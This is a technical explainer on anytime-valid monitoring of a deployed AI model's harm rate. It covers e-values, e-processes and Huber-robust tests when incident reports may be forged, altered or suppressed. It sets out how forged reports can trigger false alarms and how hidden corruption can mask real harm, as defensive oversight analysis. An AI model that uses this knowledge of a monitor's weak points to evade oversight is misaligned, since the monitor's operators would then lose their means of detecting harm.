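# Monitoring the harm rate of a deployed AI model with e-values when some incident reports are corrupted

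## Harm rates, incident reports and tests that stay valid at any time

The harm rate of a deployed AI model is the number of harmful events it causes per unit of use, such as per million interactions. A company that runs a model, or a regulator that supervises the company, can track this rate through incident reports, in which users, staff or outsiders state that the model caused or nearly caused harm. These reports accumulate in a log as use of the model grows. Whoever monitors the log wants to find out early if the harm rate has passed the level they will tolerate, without withdrawing a sound model because of a chance cluster of incidents.

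E-values measure statistical evidence in a way that suits monitoring. An operator can check the evidence after every report and stop whenever it seems sufficient, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm still stays below a limit chosen beforehand. This guarantee assumes that the reports are genuine. In practice, people invent, change or withhold reports, or fill them in badly, and how much of the guarantee remains depends on who can tamper with the log and how.

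### What the monitor consists of

Monitoring a deployed model requires a log of harm reports and a count of the interactions during which harm could have occurred, called the exposure. The operator sets a tolerated harm rate, and the null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or below it. The alarm goes off when the data contradict this hypothesis strongly enough. The operator also sets a false-alarm level, α, which is the largest probability they will accept of ever raising an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. The running example uses a tolerated rate of 10 harm reports per million interactions, a feared rate of 20, and an α of 5%. It assumes that every harmful event produces exactly one report, so the rate of genuine reports equals the harm rate.

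Reports deserve this attention because people often notice failures that automatic checks miss. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a collection of failures in AI systems, 19 of the 36 incidents with verifiable public sources set off no monitoring alert and were found through audits, manual review or user complaints. The collection leans towards incidents with documented harm, so this share is a poor guide to failures in general.

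Report counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much the model was used, though. Forty reports in March after twenty in February may mean that the model got worse, or that twice as many people used it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore accounts for exposure, to separate AI systems that do more harm from those that are just used more. It also treats the number of recorded incidents as a lower bound on the harm.

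The data can come in two forms. In the first, a person or a classifier labels every interaction 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. In the second, only harmful events leave a record, and the operator compares the number of reports with the exposure. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, describe the same split in web experiments. The system logs an event only when a visitor signs up, so the analyst has to infer failures by waiting for some fixed interval, and the result can depend on its length. Harm from an AI model raises the same difficulty, since a user may discover weeks later that a piece of advice was bad. Comparing reports with exposure avoids having to label each unreported interaction, but it requires a model for how reports arrive.

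Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes the general case for monitoring deployed language models this way. Users adapt to earlier answers, prompts change over time and companies update their models, so a measurement from before release may no longer be accurate. Xie scores each completed interaction and raises an alarm the first time a running statistic of those scores passes a threshold. The statistic and threshold must still be chosen so that the test stays valid under continuous monitoring.

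### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Suppose the operator decides to look once, after one million interactions. If the harm rate equals the tolerated 10 per million, the expected number of reports is 10. Under the usual Poisson model for counts of rare independent events, the probability of 16 or more reports is then about 4.9%. An alarm at 16 reports is therefore a valid 5% test, provided the operator looks only that once.

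Most operators look at the data every week, and each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates this habit by comparing two groups of pupils who do not differ. A rule that declares a difference whenever the p-value drops below 0.05 did so wrongly in 19.5% of runs within the first 10 looks and in 37.6% within 100. (A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as those observed.) These figures depend on the number and spacing of the looks. For safety monitoring in a clinical trial, *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020) puts the false-alarm probability of a repeated one-sided 5% test for harm at about 20%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that someone who can keep testing indefinitely will reject a true null hypothesis with probability 100%.

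People who take extra looks at the data have good reasons. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix kept rerunning tests designed for a single use while they tried out new software on a small share of users. Testing late lets a defect harm more users, but testing too early may miss it. The operator of an AI model faces the same choice with higher stakes, so using a test that stays valid under repeated looks is better than forbidding them.

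### E-values, e-processes and the bettor's wealth

An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from data, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2025) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the name is only about five years old, but that e-values have been used in statistics for most of a century. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. If a nonnegative quantity reached 20 in more than one case out of 20, those cases alone would push its average above 1. So under the null hypothesis, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α (Markov's inequality), and a 5% test can reject when the e-value reaches 20.

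That argument covers a single look at a time fixed in advance. Monitoring a stream of data also requires a stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has already happened. "Stop at the fifth report" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the worst week" is not, because it requires knowing the future. An e-process is a running measure of evidence, E₁, E₂ and so on, whose value at every stopping time is an e-value. This is a much stronger requirement than having an e-value at each fixed time. Repeated p-values fail to meet the same kind of requirement, because each one is valid at its own fixed time but the one at which an analyst decides to stop, based on the results so far, is not.

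Most e-processes can be interpreted in terms of gambling, and *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) places this interpretation at the centre of the field. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each interaction, stakes part of it on the outcome "harmful", at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were exactly at the tolerated level. The e-process is the bettor's current wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. If the true rate is higher than the tolerated level, a sensible strategy makes the wealth grow. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) calls the fair game, where expected wealth stays constant, a test martingale, and a game with the odds against the bettor a test supermartingale. If the model is safer than the tolerated level, the odds are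 against the bettor, so the wealth shrinks on average and false alarms become even rarer.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a guarantee for all moments at once. If E is an e-process and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

To prove the inequality, suppose the bettor quits when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or at some distant closing time if that comes first. Quitting early only replaces the remaining bets, which gain nothing on average, with no bets, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. Every run that reaches 1/α ends with at least that much, and no run ends below zero, so the share of runs that reach 1/α by the closing time is at most α. This bound holds however late the closing time is, so it also holds with no closing time, which proves the inequality. A guarantee like this is called anytime-valid because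 it holds at every moment simultaneously, so the operator can stop at will.

Readers who prefer p-values can have one. Divide 1 by the highest value the e-process has reached so far, and the result is an anytime-valid p-value, which falls to α or below at some time with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true. It never goes back up. Ramdas and Wang find this slightly misleading as a summary of evidence, and compare it to judging a company by the greatest wealth it ever had. The e-process itself can fall again when harmless use accumulates. (The guarantee covers one run of the monitor, and an operator who resets the wealth to 1 after an alarm starts a new run with a new chance of error.)

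### Two formulas for the evidence

For labelled interactions, let Y be the label of the next interaction and p₀ the tolerated probability of harm, here 0.00001. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − p₀),

where λ sets the size of the bet. Ramdas and Wang derive this factor for any quantity between 0 and 1. Under the null hypothesis the average of Y is at most p₀, so the average factor is at most 1, and keeping λ between 0 and 1/p₀ ensures that the wealth never turns negative. The operator may change λ from one interaction to the next, as long as each choice comes before the label.

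The fastest-growing bet against a feared probability of 0.00002 has λ very close to 1. A harmful interaction then doubles the wealth, and a harmless one multiplies it by about 0.99999. A million harmless interactions therefore multiply the wealth by about e⁻¹⁰, or roughly 1/22,000. Recovering that loss takes between 14 and 15 doublings.

The second kind of data leads to nearly the same place. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, study the arrival of crash reports and support calls, and use the likelihood ratio, that is, the probability of the observed arrivals under the feared rate divided by their probability under the tolerated one. If the feared rate is a fixed multiple e^θ of the tolerated rate, the ratio depends only on the number of reports N and on the number Λ₀ that one would expect at the tolerated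 rate:

E = exp(θN − (e^θ − 1)Λ₀).

In the running example the multiple is 2, so θ = ln 2, and V million interactions should bring Λ₀ = 10V reports. The formula becomes

E = 2ᴺ · exp(−10V).

Each report doubles E and each stretch of use without reports shrinks it, as in the bets on labelled interactions. For a Poisson count N with mean m, the average of 2ᴺ is eᵐ. At the tolerated rate m is 10V, so this average cancels the factor e⁻¹⁰ⱽ in E, and the average of E is exactly 1. At any lower rate it is below 1, so E is an e-value. It remains one when traffic varies, because traffic enters only through V. However, the Poisson model treats reports as independent, so a single fault that harms fifty people in an hour violates the model even when all fifty reports are honest.

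### The clean example

Suppose the operator has received 23 reports after 1.2 million interactions, compared with the 12 expected at the tolerated rate. Then E = 2²³ · e⁻¹², or about 51.5. This is above the alarm line of 20 for α = 5%, so the operator raises the alarm. The operator would also have raised it at 22 reports, where E is about 26, but not at 21. If 51.5 is the highest value of E so far, the anytime-valid p-value is 0.019. If the next 300,000 interactions then produced no reports, E would drop to about 2.6, but the p-value would remain 0.019.

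Solving for N gives the number of reports that triggers an alarm at each level of exposure.

| Interactions (millions) | Reports expected at the tolerated rate | Reports expected at the feared rate | Reports needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| 5.0 | 50 | 100 | 77 |

At one million interactions, the single-look test needs 16 reports and the e-process needs 19. The e-process needs three more because it also allows the operator to look at all other times.

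The natural logarithm of E, measured in nats, gives an estimate of how long a real problem takes to show. At a true rate of 20 per million, reports add 20 ln 2 nats per million interactions and exposure subtracts 10, so the logarithm grows by about 3.86. The alarm line is at ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which takes about 3.00/3.86 = 0.78 million interactions to reach. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, recommend the same division for planning a trial. The 0.78 million figure is a first-order estimate because it ignores how far the last report carries E past the line, and individual runs will vary widely around it. At the tolerated rate, the logarithm falls by about 3.07 nats per million interactions. A typical run then has an E near 0.05 after a million interactions, although the average over all runs is still 1 because a few runs have a much larger E.

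The actual false-alarm probability is somewhat below 5%. E can cross 20 only by doubling, so it lies between 20 and 40 when the alarm sounds, and the probability of a false alarm at the tolerated rate must lie between 1/40 and 1/20. Lindon and Kallus state their bound as an equality, which would hold only if the evidence changed without jumps. In simulations of a trial with no treatment effect and 20 interim looks, Sokolova and Sokolov's e-value rule also erred less often than permitted, in 1.2% of runs rather than 2.5%. An ordinary test repeated at the same looks erred in 14.8%.

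One weakness of the formula is that it depends on the feared rate. With a bet tuned to 20 per million, log-evidence grows only if the true rate exceeds 10/ln 2, or about 14.4 per million. This monitor will therefore probably never flag a model that causes 12 harmful events per million, even though that rate is over the limit. Lindon and Kallus instead average the likelihood ratio over many possible multiples. The log-evidence then grows at any true rate r other than the tolerated one, eventually at r ln(r/10) − (r − 10) nats per million interactions. For r = 12 that is 0.19, so an alarm would take about 16 million interactions. Spreading the bets also reduces the evidence, so the actual wait would be longer. Their average also includes multiples below 1, which an operator who cares only about excess harm would have to leave out, because otherwise a very safe model would set off the alarm.

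Whether continuous monitoring is less efficient depends on the comparison. Ramdas and Wang take a coin that may be fair or may land heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error at 5%. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which tracks the same likelihood ratio and may also stop in favour of fairness, needs about 139 on average when the coin is biased. The e-value does worse when compared with a boundary tuned to a schedule of planned looks. With 20 planned looks, Sokolova and Sokolov found that the e-value detected a real treatment effect in 72.3% of runs and the tuned boundary in 86.1%. When they looked after every pair of patients, the e-value detected the effect in 75% of runs and the tuned boundary in 10%. That second result is somewhat suspect because the tuned boundary also missed its own error target (4.3% instead of 2.5%), which suggests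 an unstable test statistic in the first few pairs more than a defect of planned boundaries. A fixed schedule is hard to keep for an incident log anyway, because reports arrive at random and nobody can say when the monitoring will end.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies the 1/α threshold to individual answers from a language model. A checking program scores the answer after each step, and the monitor flags the answer once the likelihood ratio of "wrong" to "right" passes 1/α. The exact guarantee requires the true distribution of the scores. If engineers estimate that distribution from a sample, the guarantee is weaker and holds only for most samples. A monitor of harm rates also depends on its data, because the average factor is at most 1 only when the reports reflect what the model did.

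### How a report can be corrupt

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies rigged votes on public rankings of AI models and distinguishes records an attacker inserts from records an attacker overwrites. Both can happen to an incident log, as can two other kinds of damage.

- Forged reports describe events that never took place, as when a rival or an angry user files complaints from fake accounts.
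- Altered reports began as genuine records, and someone with access to the log or the labels then changed their content, for instance from harmless to harmful.
- Suppressed reports concern real harm but never reach the log, because someone blocked, deleted or discouraged them.
- Careless reports come from honest people who file the same event twice, blame the wrong model or misjudge what happened.

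Statisticians often model all of this as a small fixed chance that any given observation is bad, which fits careless errors better than a deliberate campaign. A suppressed report halves E and delays the alarm, but it cannot cause a false alarm. A forged report doubles E, and Khosravi and Huo observe that a burst of forgeries can push a bettor's wealth past any threshold. In the running example, five forged reports within the first 47,000 interactions are enough to raise the alarm on a model that has harmed no one.

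## Theory when each observation has a bounded chance of corruption

Five forged reports can set off the monitor in the running example because each one doubles the evidence, but with richer data one bad record can be enough. Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a harm score, and these scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 while the model is sound and 1 after it has gone wrong. The likelihood ratio multiplies the evidence by e^(x − 1/2) for each score x. A score of 1 multiplies it by about 1.6. A score of 10, which could come from a software fault or a single altered record, multiplies it by about 13,000 and sets off the alarm from almost any starting point. A score of −10 divides the evidence by about 36,000. If the model is harmful, each genuine score adds an average of 0.5 to the natural log of the evidence, so the monitor would need about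 21 genuine scores to recover.

Wald's sequential test multiplies the same ratios and has the same weakness. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observed that a single factor near zero or infinity can upset the product. He proposed capping how much each observation can count, to prevent a small minority of observations from ever overriding the majority.

### Corruption as a neighbourhood of distributions

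To analyse such a cap, Huber first had to define a limited amount of corruption. In the contamination model that now carries Huber's name, each observation comes from the intended distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary source H with probability ε:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH.

Nothing restricts H, so it may produce the most misleading value every time.

Huber's other model uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The total-variation ball of radius ε around P contains every distribution within ε of P. It includes every distribution the contamination model allows, and others. If P makes 10% of labels harmful and ε is 2%, the harmful share can be anywhere from 9.8% to 11.8% under contamination and from 8% to 12% in the ball. The ball is larger because it lets corruption depend on what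 the genuine record contained, as long as the total chance of a change is at most ε per observation. For example, it covers an insider who changes only harmful labels to harmless ones, which the contamination model does not.

### The clipped ratio and the least favourable pair

Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the data under the null hypothesis and the feared alternative. Huber replaced the ratio p₁/p₀ with a clipped version that has a floor c′ and a ceiling c″:

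π(x) = max{c′, min(c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x))}.

For the harm scores with ε = 1%, the contamination model gives a ceiling of about 4.85 and a floor of about 0.21. Because of the ceiling, every score above roughly 2.1 counts the same.

These limits come from asking how contamination could make a sound model look most guilty. Start with P₀, scale it down by 1 − ε, and put the freed probability on scores where p₁/p₀ is high, until the ratio of the two contaminated distributions is level at c″ throughout that region. The total probability must be 1, which determines the ceiling:

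(1 − ε) · {P₀[p₁/p₀ < c″] + P₁[p₁/p₀ ≥ c″]/c″} = 1.

The opposite step makes a harmful model look as safe as contamination permits, and determines c′. The resulting distributions, Q₀ and Q₁, are a least favourable pair, which Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal e-variables under constraints*, define as a pair, one from each neighbourhood, that makes the testing problem hardest. A likelihood-ratio test between Q₀ and Q₁ has error probabilities under every other distribution that are no larger than under the member of the pair from the same neighbourhood. The ratio of Q₁ to Q₀ is exactly π, so guarding against infinitely many distributions reduces to a test between two.

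Whether such pairs exist depends on how corruption is measured. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, notes that they exist at any sample size for contamination and total-variation neighbourhoods, but that tests of this kind can fail to exist for neighbourhoods based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions.

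Huber's sequential test multiplies the clipped ratios. It stops in favour of the null hypothesis when the product falls to a lower limit a, and in favour of the alternative when it rises to an upper limit b. For any limits, no permitted contamination makes either error more likely than the least favourable pair does. Twenty years later Pham, in *Robust Sequential Testing*, proved that the test also asymptotically minimises the worst-case expected sample size as the two hypotheses approach each other and the contamination shrinks at a suitable rate. But Huber gave no method for choosing a and b to achieve a particular false-alarm level, so an operator who wants 5% would not know where to set the alarm threshold b.

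Clipping has a safety drawback because it discounts a real catastrophe with a score of 10 as much as a forged one. Huber remarked that the discordant minority may be a prime source of information for improving the model, so an operator should investigate clipped scores individually as well as count them.

### A version with a chosen false-alarm level

Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, supplied the missing alarm line by turning Huber's product into an e-process. They divide each clipped ratio by a constant,

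D = (mean of π under P₀) + (c″ − c′)ε,

and multiply the evidence by π(x)/D after each observation. The alarm sounds when the product reaches 1/α.

Their guarantee covers an adaptive adversary. Before each observation, the adversary studies all the past data and picks any distribution within total-variation distance ε of P₀, from which the next observation then comes. The adversary may change plans after every observation. The evidence is still a test supermartingale, for three reasons:

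1. Whatever has happened so far, the distribution Q of the next observation lies within ε of P₀.
2. Since π always lies between c′ and c″, its mean under Q is at most D. The most that an adversary can do with ε of probability is to move it from outcomes where π equals c′ to outcomes where π equals c″, which adds (c″ − c′)ε to the mean.
3. The mean of π/D, given the past, is therefore at most 1, so the product does not grow on average.

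Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm by α. The proof works with any floor and ceiling, not only Huber's, so a bad choice of limits would slow the test down but not make it invalid. The unclipped ratio fails because, without a ceiling, no constant D is large enough.

For the harm scores, the mean of π under P₀ is 0.961 and the allowance for corruption is 0.046, so D is about 1.01. Under the contamination model alone, dividing by D would be unnecessary, because the worst possible mean is 0.99 × 0.961 + 0.01 × 4.85 = 1. Huber's own product could therefore have used the threshold 1/α. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* restates the general result that the likelihood ratio of a least favourable pair is an e-value, and the one with the fastest worst-case growth. Dividing by D extends the guarantee to the wider total-variation ball.

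No single score can now multiply the evidence by more than about 4.8. Two extreme scores at the start would still set off an alarm at the 5% level, because 4.8² is about 23 and the threshold is 20. The guarantee still holds because each score has at most a 1% chance of corruption whatever came before, so the chance that the first two are both corrupted is at most 1 in 10,000. That assumption fails if an attacker can place two bad records at will, as in a burst of forgeries.

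The adversary here chooses the distribution of each observation before it arrives. A different adversary could wait until a dataset of fixed size is complete and then tamper with a fraction ε of it. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that a clipped test designed for 2ε still works against this second adversary, but that result does not give the operator a test that stays valid at every moment.

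### How large ε may be, and what protection costs

Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the total-variation distance between P₀ and P₁. Otherwise the balls around the two hypotheses overlap, and no test can tell whether a distribution in the overlap comes from a sound model or a harmful one, because corrupted data from either could produce it. The two score distributions are 0.383 apart, so the method works for any ε below about 19%.

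Within that limit, the evidence against a harmful model grows exponentially under the conditions of their theorem. Saha and Ramdas assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution within ε of P₁, and show that the log-evidence per observation settles at a rate of at least

KL(Q₁, Q₀) − 2ε log(c″/c′) − log(1 + 2(c″ − c′)ε).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of the first distribution to the second when the data come from the first. It is the fastest growth rate possible when both distributions are known. For the harm scores with ε = 1%, the three terms are 0.415, 0.063 and 0.089, which leaves 0.263 nats per score.

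That bound is cautious. The logarithm of π also has a limited range, so the argument in step 2 applies to it directly and gives a worst-case rate of about 0.40. With genuine data the rate is about 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the unclipped test. The clipped test therefore takes about 7 scores to reach the alarm line of 3.00 nats instead of 6, or between 7 and 8 under the worst permitted corruption. In this example, protection against 1% corruption requires one or two extra observations.

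As ε goes to 0, the floor and ceiling move out to the extremes of the unclipped ratio, D approaches 1, and the growth rate approaches KL(P₁, P₀), which is 0.50 here. A very small allowance therefore barely reduces the growth rate if KL(P₁, P₀) is finite.

The same paper extends the method to hypotheses that contain many distributions. For a null hypothesis such as "the harm rate is at or below the tolerated level", and for a wide class of common distributions, it is enough to build the test at the boundary, which here is the tolerated level. If the operator has no particular alternative distribution in mind, they can estimate one from past data. Because the operator fixes this estimate before the next observation arrives, a poor estimate delays the alarm but does not weaken the false-alarm guarantee. Saha and Ramdas recommend robust estimates, such as the median for normal data, so that corrupted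 records do not also distort the bets.

### Yes/no labels

When labels are either harmful or harmless, the robust test reduces to an ordinary test. Let p₀ and p₁ be the tolerated and feared probabilities of a harmful label. A single probability determines a distribution on two outcomes, so the total-variation ball of radius ε around p₀ is the interval from p₀ − ε to p₀ + ε. Corruption can raise the probability of a harmful label to at most p₀ + ε for a sound model, and lower it to no less than p₁ − ε for a harmful one. These two extremes form the least favourable pair, so the robust test is the standard likelihood-ratio test of Bernoulli(p₀ + ε) against Bernoulli(p₁ − ε), where Bernoulli(p) means that each label is harmful with probability p.

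The constant D leads to the same place. The clipped ratio equals c″ for a harmful label and c′ for a harmless one, so

D = p₀c″ + (1 − p₀)c′ + (c″ − c′)ε = (p₀ + ε)c″ + (1 − p₀ − ε)c′,

which is the mean of the clipped ratio when the probability of harm is p₀ + ε. After the division, the factor has mean exactly 1 at p₀ + ε and less at any lower probability. Any floor and ceiling therefore yield a fair bet against p₀ + ε, and they affect only the size of the bet. The pair for the total-variation ball gives D = 1 and a bet on p₁ − ε.

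Suppose reviewers label conversations that a filter has already flagged, so harm is common. The operator tolerates 10% harmful labels, wants to detect a rate of 20%, and allows for a corruption chance of ε = 2%. The robust test compares 12% with 18%. A harmful label multiplies the evidence by 0.18/0.12 = 1.5, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.82/0.88, or about 0.93. Without the allowance for corruption, the factors would be 2 and about 0.89.

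If corruption steadily raises the harmful share from 10% to 12%, the ordinary test's factor has a mean of 1.02, so its wealth is no longer a supermartingale. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is then between 14% and 21%, although the operator asked for at most 5%. The robust test, which allows for the corruption, keeps this probability below 5%.

Protecting against corruption delays the alarm more here than it did for the scores. If the labels are genuine and 20% are harmful, the ordinary test needs about 67 labels to reach the alarm line and the robust test about 122. If corruption hides two percentage points of that harm, the robust test needs about 199. A true rate of 11.5% with no corruption produces the same data as a true rate of 10% with permitted corruption, so no valid test can flag the higher rate with probability above 5%.

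The two allowances can differ. Gül derives least favourable pairs for total-variation balls of different sizes, and for yes/no labels this means adding one allowance to p₀ and subtracting another from p₁. An operator who worries more about fabricated harm than hidden harm can make the allowance added to p₀ larger. Only that allowance affects the false-alarm guarantee.

In the running example, an ε of one per million changes the test from 10 against 20 per million to 11 against 19. ε must stay below half the distance between the hypotheses, which here is five per million interactions.

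### Estimating an average from corrupted data

An operator may want to estimate the model's harm rate as well as test whether it has passed a limit. A confidence sequence gives an updated interval after each observation, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value. In *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) constructed the first confidence sequences they knew of that withstand corruption. They assume that the genuine data have an unknown mean μ and a variance of at most σ², and that the observed data come from a distribution within total-variation distance ε of the genuine one. The operator must know σ and ε.

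Their method does not need a likelihood ratio, and so it does not need a model of the scores either. It limits each observation with an influence function φ. For x between 0 and 1,

φ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2).

From x = 1 onwards φ stays at log 2, and for negative x it is the mirror image, with a minimum of −log 2. Near zero φ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary observations count nearly in full. To test a candidate mean m, the bettor multiplies the wealth after each observation X by

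exp{φ(λ(X − m))} / (1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε),

where λ is again the size of the bet. The numerator always lies between 1/2 and 2. That range has a width of 1.5, so corruption can raise its mean by at most 1.5ε, by the argument that Saha and Ramdas later used for the clipped ratio. The rest of the denominator covers the genuine data, because exp{φ(x)} is never more than 1 + x + x²/2. If m is the true mean, the average factor is therefore at most 1.

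A companion process bets that the mean is lower than m. Each process gets half of the error allowance, and the confidence sequence keeps every m that neither has rejected. With a constant λ, these are the values for which

|φ(λ(X₁ − m)) + … + φ(λ(Xₜ − m))| ≤ log(2/α) + t · log(1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε).

A confidence sequence can narrow towards a point as uncorrupted data accumulate, but corruption prevents its width from shrinking below about σ√ε. This is because the same log can come from genuine scores with different means. If every recorded score is 0, the genuine scores may all have been 0, or a fraction ε of them may have equalled σ/√ε before corruption changed them to 0. In the second case, the genuine scores have a variance within the permitted σ² and a mean of ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. A valid interval must therefore usually contain both 0 and σ√ε, however long the log is. Wang and Ramdas state that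 this limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The floor on the width also changes how the operator should bet. In earlier confidence sequences, the bets usually shrank as data accumulated. Here the penalty of 1.5ε applies to every observation regardless of bet size, so it would eventually outweigh shrinking bets and the interval would widen without limit. Wang and Ramdas therefore keep the bet size λ constant at √ε/(2σ). They prove that for ε up to 1/7, the width is at most 28σ√ε with high probability once enough data have arrived. For ε = 1%, with a 5% allowance for each kind of failure, this takes about 3,000 observations and gives a width of at most 2.8σ, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.1σ.

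The factor of 28 comes from the proof and is not used to construct the interval. If the data are in fact clean and rarely fall far from the mean, the width given by the formula above approaches about 0.64σ. That is still wide for a monitor, and a better estimate requires either less corruption or stronger assumptions about the data.

Wang and Ramdas did not know whether a robust interval requires knowing ε in advance. Khosravi and Huo cite a 2024 result by Agrawal and colleagues showing that no useful robust anytime-valid interval exists without a known limit on contamination. An operator therefore has to justify ε with evidence from outside the data, for example by auditing a random sample of records.

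For data between 0 and 1, Wang and Ramdas also offer a simpler bet, which multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(X − μ) − ε|λ|.

They compare the last term to an insurance cost. It is proportional to the bet, so it is zero when the bettor stakes nothing. If the labels are yes/no, λ is positive and μ is the tolerated probability p₀, the factor becomes 1 + λ(X − (p₀ + ε)). This is the ordinary bet on labelled interactions with p₀ + ε as the tolerated probability, which agrees with the reduction above.

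### A test that learns the actual harm rate

A test built on a least favourable pair is designed for the hardest case. If the model is far more harmful than assumed, the bets are too small, and if it is only slightly over the limit, they may be too large to gain anything. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, keep the total-variation ball around the null hypothesis but do not specify an alternative. Their test is designed to detect every distribution outside the ball, nearly as fast as possible for whichever one is true.

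The data fall into d categories, such as types of harm plus "harmless", and Pᵢ is the probability of category i under the null hypothesis. Before each observation, the monitor estimates the current probabilities U from past counts, with one imaginary observation added to each category so that no estimate is zero. If U lies inside the ball, the monitor does not bet. Otherwise it multiplies the evidence by Uᵢ/Pᵢ for the category that occurs, clipped between a floor a and a ceiling b. These solve

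Σ max(aPᵢ − Uᵢ, 0) = aε and Σ max(Uᵢ − bPᵢ, 0) = bε.

The clipped ratio is the likelihood ratio of U to the distribution in the ball closest to U in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The monitor therefore compares its best estimate of what is happening with the explanation involving corruption that best fits that estimate. For yes/no labels with an estimated harm probability u above p₀ + ε, the factors are u/(p₀ + ε) for a harmful label and (1 − u)/(1 − p₀ − ε) for a harmless one. This is again a test against p₀ + ε, with u in place of p₁ − ε.

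The ball extends downwards as well as upwards, so this test would eventually raise an alarm about a model that is much safer than the tolerated level. An operator who cares only about excess harm should not bet whenever u is below p₀ + ε. The published proof of validity assumes independent draws from one distribution in the ball. But its key step is that each factor has a mean of at most 1 under every distribution in the ball, so the guarantee also holds when an adversary picks a new distribution from the ball for each observation.

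Because the test's bet is learned from the data, the test can accumulate less evidence than the best fixed valid bet chosen in hindsight. With two categories, its log-evidence after n observations is at most log(n + 1) nats lower, whatever the data. As α goes to 0, the expected wait approaches log(1/α)/Γ, where Γ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution to the closest one in the ball. No valid test that is certain to detect the problem eventually can have a shorter expected wait than this.

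However, a false-alarm level of 5% is some distance from that limit. The table gives estimates of how many labels the average log-evidence needs to reach the alarm line, again using the reviewers' labels, with a tolerated rate of 10% and ε = 2%.

| Observed share of harmful labels | Fixed test of 12% against 18% | Ideal test that knows the share | Adaptive test with the largest learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
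| 14% | probably never | 1,655 | 6,500 |
| 18% | 199 | 199 | 630 |
| 20% | 122 | 116 | 340 |
| 40% | 25 | 12 | 25 |

The adaptive test usually loses less evidence while learning than this maximum, so the last column is pessimistic. Even so, the fixed test is hard to beat when the operator has guessed the size of the problem well. The adaptive test is most valuable at 14%, where the fixed test loses evidence on average. It should also help when there are several categories and the harm takes a form nobody predicted.

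When the harm rate is only just above p₀ + ε, the monitor has to estimate how small the excess is before it can bet sensibly, so Saha and Ramdas add a second process that works in blocks of doubling length. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on observations, this process measures the excess over p₀ + ε in all the data so far, bets in proportion to that excess during the next block, and then sets the winnings aside. Each block has its own share of the starting capital, so losses in one block don't reduce the capital of the others. For example, if the limit is 12% and 20% of the labels so far were harmful, a harmful label in the next block multiplies that block's capital by about 1.31 and a harmless one multiplies it by about 0.95.

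With this process, halving the excess roughly quadruples the expected wait, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly, and no valid test can improve on that order of growth across all small excesses. The operator can keep both guarantees by putting half of the initial capital into each process, which lowers the log of the capital by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, relative to the better process alone. The waiting-time results apply when the observations are independent draws from one distribution once the model has become harmful, so they do not cover an adversary who hides the harm in some weeks and lets it show in others.

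## Theory of what a corrupted percentage means when harm is rare

The robust test for yes/no labels needs a value for ε, which must stay below five per million interactions in the running example. People usually discuss data quality in percentages, but "1% of the data may be wrong" can mean 1% of all interactions or 1% of the reports that reach the log. When harm is rare, corruption in 1% of all interactions makes monitoring hopeless, while corruption in 1% of the reports barely affects it.

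### One per cent of all interactions

Suppose a classifier labels every interaction, and up to 1% of its labels may be wrong. At the tolerated rate, a million interactions contain 10 harmful ones and up to 10,000 wrong labels. The robust null hypothesis therefore covers every observed rate up to 10,010 per million, or about 1%, so a model could cause a thousand times the tolerated harm without producing any grounds for an alarm. Wrong labels can also hide up to 10,000 harmful interactions per million, so the true rate must exceed 20,010 per million, or about 2%, before a valid test can be relied on to detect it. This follows from the condition in Saha and Ramdas that ε, the corrupted fraction, be less than half the distance between the hypotheses.

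The 2% figure assumes the total-variation ball, in which someone who sees the labels chooses which ones to change. In Huber's contamination model, arbitrary labels instead replace a random 1% of the labels. This hides only 1% of the harmful labels, so the true rate has to exceed about 1.01%.

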